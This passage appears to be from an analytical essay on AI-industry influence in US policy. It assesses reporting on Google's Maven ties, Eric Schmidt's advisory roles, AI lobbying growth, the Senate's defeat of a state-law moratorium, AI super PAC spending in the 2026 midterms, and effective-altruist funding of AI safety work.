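The spokesperson did not explain how public data tools differ from the training data Google had accumulated, and the word "currently" does not rule out earlier help from engineers. Google also did not explain how it had judged CAPE's police drones against its principles at the time, which excluded surveillance that violated international norms. However, the emails describe what Gradient offered to all its companies, and the article does not establish that Cogniac used any of Google's data for the Army. A trade publication had described Cogniac's Army work in 2017, the year Google launched the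 fund, so that work may have begun without Google's help.

The employees' complaint about disclosure is the strongest part of the story. They learned about Maven only after Google signed the contract, and its investments in outside companies made similar work harder for them to notice.

### Eric Schmidt and the Pentagon's advisers

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had a more direct role in military policy. From 2016 to 2020, he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon on technology, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. The Intercept reported in its coverage of Maven that the board compared the race for military AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Schmidt's term covered the whole of Google's Maven contract, but that alone is not evidence that he helped Google get it.

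Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. EPIC, a privacy research group, notes that the commission's members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, all of which compete for defense contracts. In 2021 the commission recommended that the government "significantly increase spending on artificial intelligence".

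In December 2022 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) announced her letter about Schmidt's investments. Her office cited reports that companies he had invested in had won Pentagon contracts worth millions of dollars, and said this "may have created a direct financial conflict of interest" with his work as chair of the two bodies. Warren wrote that his investments and the lack of public disclosure made the boards look like a tool for "influence-peddling and profiteering". Neither body awarded contracts, and higher spending on AI would have helped many companies in which Schmidt had no stake. Warren's point about disclosure is harder to answer, because outsiders who do not know what an adviser owns cannot tell whether the adviser profits from a recommendation.

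Former Democratic officials had similar ties to the industry. The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon for Lucrative Defense* (2018) describes WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm that helps technology companies sell to the Pentagon and keeps its client list secret. Robert Work, who had launched Maven, joined the firm and then publicly criticized Google's employees for creating "an enormous moral hazard". His support for the program predated the job, but his audience could not know whether WestExec's clients would benefit from it. Michèle Flournoy, one of the firm's founders, said that Google was not a client "yet". WestExec had a partnership with Google's in-house think tank, Jigsaw, which described the arrangement as sharing information.

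### Anduril since 2019

Political spending by military AI companies has grown along with their business. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine of these companies increased their defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, which is still small compared with what the five largest defense contractors spend. Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political money, counts $2.2 million in Anduril-linked contributions to 197 recipients for the 2026 elections. The recipients include Democrats such as George Whitesides and Ed Case, so the company's donors no longer support only Luckey's party.

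Anduril now has billions of dollars in contracts, including a military deal that could reach $20 billion, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026).

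## Money and lobbying in the fight over AI regulation

AI companies lobby over the rules they will have to follow and the contracts they hope to win. Fang's August 2025 article on former members of Congress who lobby on AI covers both, but it does not deal with super PACs, think tanks or the donors who fund AI safety research. None of the other summaries on his RealClearInvestigations page, which ends in October 2025, mentions AI. The evidence on super PACs, think tanks and donors comes from other reporters and watchdog groups, and it is a good test of Fang's conclusion that AI firms are taking control of policymaking.

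### The former lawmakers on Fang's list

Besides Burr and Bustos, Fang named five former members of Congress who had registered as lobbyists. Kevin Yoder, a Kansas Republican, worked for Microsoft and BigBear.ai, and Jeff Miller, a Florida Republican, worked for Palantir. William Lacy Clay, a Missouri Democrat, represented the maritime AI company Windward. Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, represented Polygraf AI and Virtualitics. Norm Coleman, the former OpenAI lobbyist, had moved to a trade group for Amazon, Apple, Google and other technology companies.

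Fang took these names and clients from disclosure filings but did not report any fees. He wrote that the entities in the filings lobbied on subjects ranging from data centers and government contracts to preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. He did not connect anyone he named to preemption. Yoder's work concerned AI for defense, national security and travel, which sounds more like an effort to win customers than to influence regulation. Coleman's campaign opposed antitrust bills. Readers can therefore learn little from the list about who is writing the rules for AI.

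More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. That number had grown by nearly 170 percent in three years. It is not comparable with Fang's 500, which counts organizations rather than people. Software and services companies accounted for only 30 percent of these lobbyists. The others worked for industries such as health care, finance and media, whose interests can conflict with those of AI developers. A publisher, for instance, may want tighter limits on how developers use its articles.

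Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another jump in the third quarter, when both parties were criticizing the industry. Fang was right that a hiring spree was under way.

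### The Senate vote on state AI laws

Lobbying disclosures rarely reveal what a client wants, but several companies asked for preemption in writing. OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a national framework that would override state laws and be "purely voluntary", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Meta and Google also asked for preemption, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal law to override state limits on developing models. TechNet, a trade association, proposed a moratorium on state laws about the most advanced models until national standards existed. Its members include Anthropic, which later funded the campaign for stricter rules, so membership in a trade group doesn't reliably show a company's own position.

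In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a much broader ban. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it would have barred states from enforcing, for ten years, any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, revised the text so that states could still pass "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reports that industry lobbyists flooded Capitol Hill to win over senators. But some Republicans had doubts. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought a decade might be too long, and Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from unauthorized uses of AI.

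The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Boondoggle's *The Bipartisan State Hatred of Trump's AI Preemption Push* attributes the defeat to significant pushback. Fang's article, published about six weeks later, does not mention the vote. The vote is the biggest problem with his conclusion, because AI companies that were taking control of policymaking would be unlikely to have lost one of their main requests almost unanimously.

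The companies' allies kept trying to stop states from regulating AI. Some considered attaching a ban to the annual defense bill, and later in 2025 President Trump issued an executive order with the same aim. Public Citizen argues that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. This claim is more plausible than Fang's, because blocking a bill takes much less power than writing one. But it is hard to prove, since Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that nobody lobbies against.

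### The case for and against a single national rule

A developer usually offers the same model in every state. If fifty legislatures set different rules, the developer must follow the strictest everywhere or withhold the product from some states. One large state could then set policy for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say. Google can afford the lawyers this would require, but a startup may not be able to, so state laws could protect the largest companies from competition. The companies also argue that strict rules would help China catch up.

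Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replies that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have all coped with local rules, and that those rules protect consumers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those industries also have federal safety standards, which limit how far the states diverge. But it exposes a gap in the companies' argument, since the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The difficulty of following fifty standards is a good reason to have one binding national standard, but a much weaker reason to have none for ten years or to adopt the voluntary framework that OpenAI requested.

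### Leading the Future and Public First Action

About two weeks after Fang's article, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that planned to spend $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support candidates of both parties who favored light regulation. Brockman's gifts are his own, so the network does not belong to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has a responsibility to be clear about its positions and how it advocates them. Voters may still find it hard to separate a company's politics from its president's.

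Public First Action, a nonprofit that received $20 million from Anthropic, supports stricter rules. One of its leaders is Chris Stewart, the former congressman Fang had listed as a lobbyist for two AI firms. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

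The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had helped lead the push for the RAISE Act, a state law with reporting requirements for AI companies. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had wanted a stricter version of the law, CNBC reported. The network's spokesman, Vlasto, denied that it opposed state laws and pointed out that it supported the RAISE Act. The network did support the final law, but only after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties.

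Super PACs that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million to help Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he still lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher. Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," according to Fortune (2026). Nobody can know how Bores would have done without the money on either side, but the race shows that the safety side can outspend the industry when it concentrates on one candidate.

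In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) analyzed the networks' filings. He found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of his work, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Fortune's total for that race is $27 million, perhaps because it includes safety groups outside the two main networks.

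By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash. Just 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Supporting likely winners does little to change who sits in Congress, but it can earn the winners' gratitude. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, since such payments can hide who finally received the money. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

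Much of the advertising had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative news site Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A voter who chose either man for those reasons expressed no opinion about AI policy, so the winners cannot fairly cite such victories as public support for the donors' views.

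Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. Because the total includes money from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides, it is a fair measure of how much AI money entered the elections but is misleading about how much the industry spent to prevent regulation.

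### Money for AI safety

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The largest is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, AI specialists who went to work in places such as the Defense Department and congressional committees. Fang's article on AI lobbyists does not mention any of this funding.

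David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, went much further than Politico. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by effective altruist billionaires, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a critical opinion piece, puts the 2025 grants of six such funders at $1.25 billion. But these funders also support other causes, such as farm animal welfare, so the total does not measure their spending on AI. A large budget also does not prove that the spending caused the distrust. People have their own reasons to worry about AI, including its effects on their jobs and privacy and, for Tennessee's musicians, its ability to copy their voices.

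The funders say they are countering an industry with far more money and have nothing to gain from the rules they support. Most AI lobbyists work for companies, and few people on the other side could pay for comparable expertise without donations. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen also deny that their organization opposes technology. They describe safety as a form of progress that can speed up innovation, and say they also fund scientific research.

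The claim that safety funders gain nothing is too strong. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. Pirate Wires reports that the company's founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, so future grants may depend heavily on Anthropic's value. Tallinn has said that his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, which makes personal greed an unlikely motive. It is also unclear whether strict rules would raise Anthropic's value by burdening weaker rivals or lower it by adding costs. Still, readers should know about these financial ties when a funder calls itself disinterested.

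### Whether funding changes views

When someone who agrees with a funder receives a grant or campaign gift from it, either the money changed the recipient's views or the funder chose someone who already held them. The order of events can often show which happened. Bores worked on the RAISE Act before the super PACs spent anything on his race, so the safety groups supported him, and Leading the Future opposed him, because of his views.

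Choosing people who already agree is still a form of influence. If a donor pays twenty like-minded researchers, legislators will hear that view more often and may mistake it for a consensus, even though the donor has changed nobody's mind. The Campaign Legal Center makes a similar point about elections, where super PAC money can determine who is able to run a serious campaign. A recipient may also become more cautious over time, because losing a major funder could mean laying off staff.

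Several recent investigations do not separate these explanations. In *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, Goldstein (2026) found that members of a Democratic commission on AI had received outsized support, which he wrote "seems intended to shape" the party's policy. The donors may well have intended that, but showing that it worked would require comparing the members' statements and votes before and after the money arrived.

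Reporting on the safety side has the same weakness. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that Anthropic's allies support organizations that warn about AI's dangers. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to trace campaigns for AI bills by two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The records are good evidence that the groups helped promote the bills. But leaders in these Republican-controlled states proposed the bills, and the groups' ties to the left do not explain why those leaders did so.

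Politico came closer to documenting a change in lawmakers' positions. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch to present AI as more of a business opportunity than a threat to humanity. It reported that the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to soften their warnings. A politician who changes position after meeting lobbyists is better evidence of influence than one who always agreed with them. Even so, the lobbyists may have persuaded the lawmakers with good arguments, or the lawmakers may have changed their minds as they learned more about AI.

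### Philanthropic and corporate money

*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* called the industry's campaign an "influence web", much as Politico had earlier described Open Philanthropy's network in Washington as a "sprawling web". The article therefore gives little support to a reader's accusation, made on a forum for effective altruists, that its reporter treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister.

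A company that lobbies against a safety rule usually saves money if it succeeds, while most donors to safety groups will not earn anything from a new reporting requirement. That is a good reason to check the company's claims about costs more carefully. But a sincere donor can still be wrong, and voters cannot remove either a billionaire from a foundation or a chief executive from a company. Reporters should therefore ask both kinds of funders whom they paid, what those people did and whether the public could find out.

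Corporate and philanthropic funders also do not line up on opposite sides of the fight over regulation. Anthropic, a company, funds the campaign for stricter rules. Koch, whose political giving long predates the argument over AI, sided with the industry, according to Politico.

In his AI article, Fang treats corporate lobbying as a serious threat, so the charge that readers made against Politico does not apply to him. Elsewhere he has been equally suspicious of wealthy donors, including the Kochs on the right and Pierre Omidyar, who funded Fang's former employer. In February 2025 he also criticized American taxpayer funding of think tanks that supported removing a presidential candidate through the courts. That record suggests he would examine Open Philanthropy as readily as he examined OpenAI's lobbyists.

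Fang's AI article names no one who lobbies for Anthropic or for a safety group, which could mislead readers into thinking that everyone hired to influence AI policy wants weaker rules.
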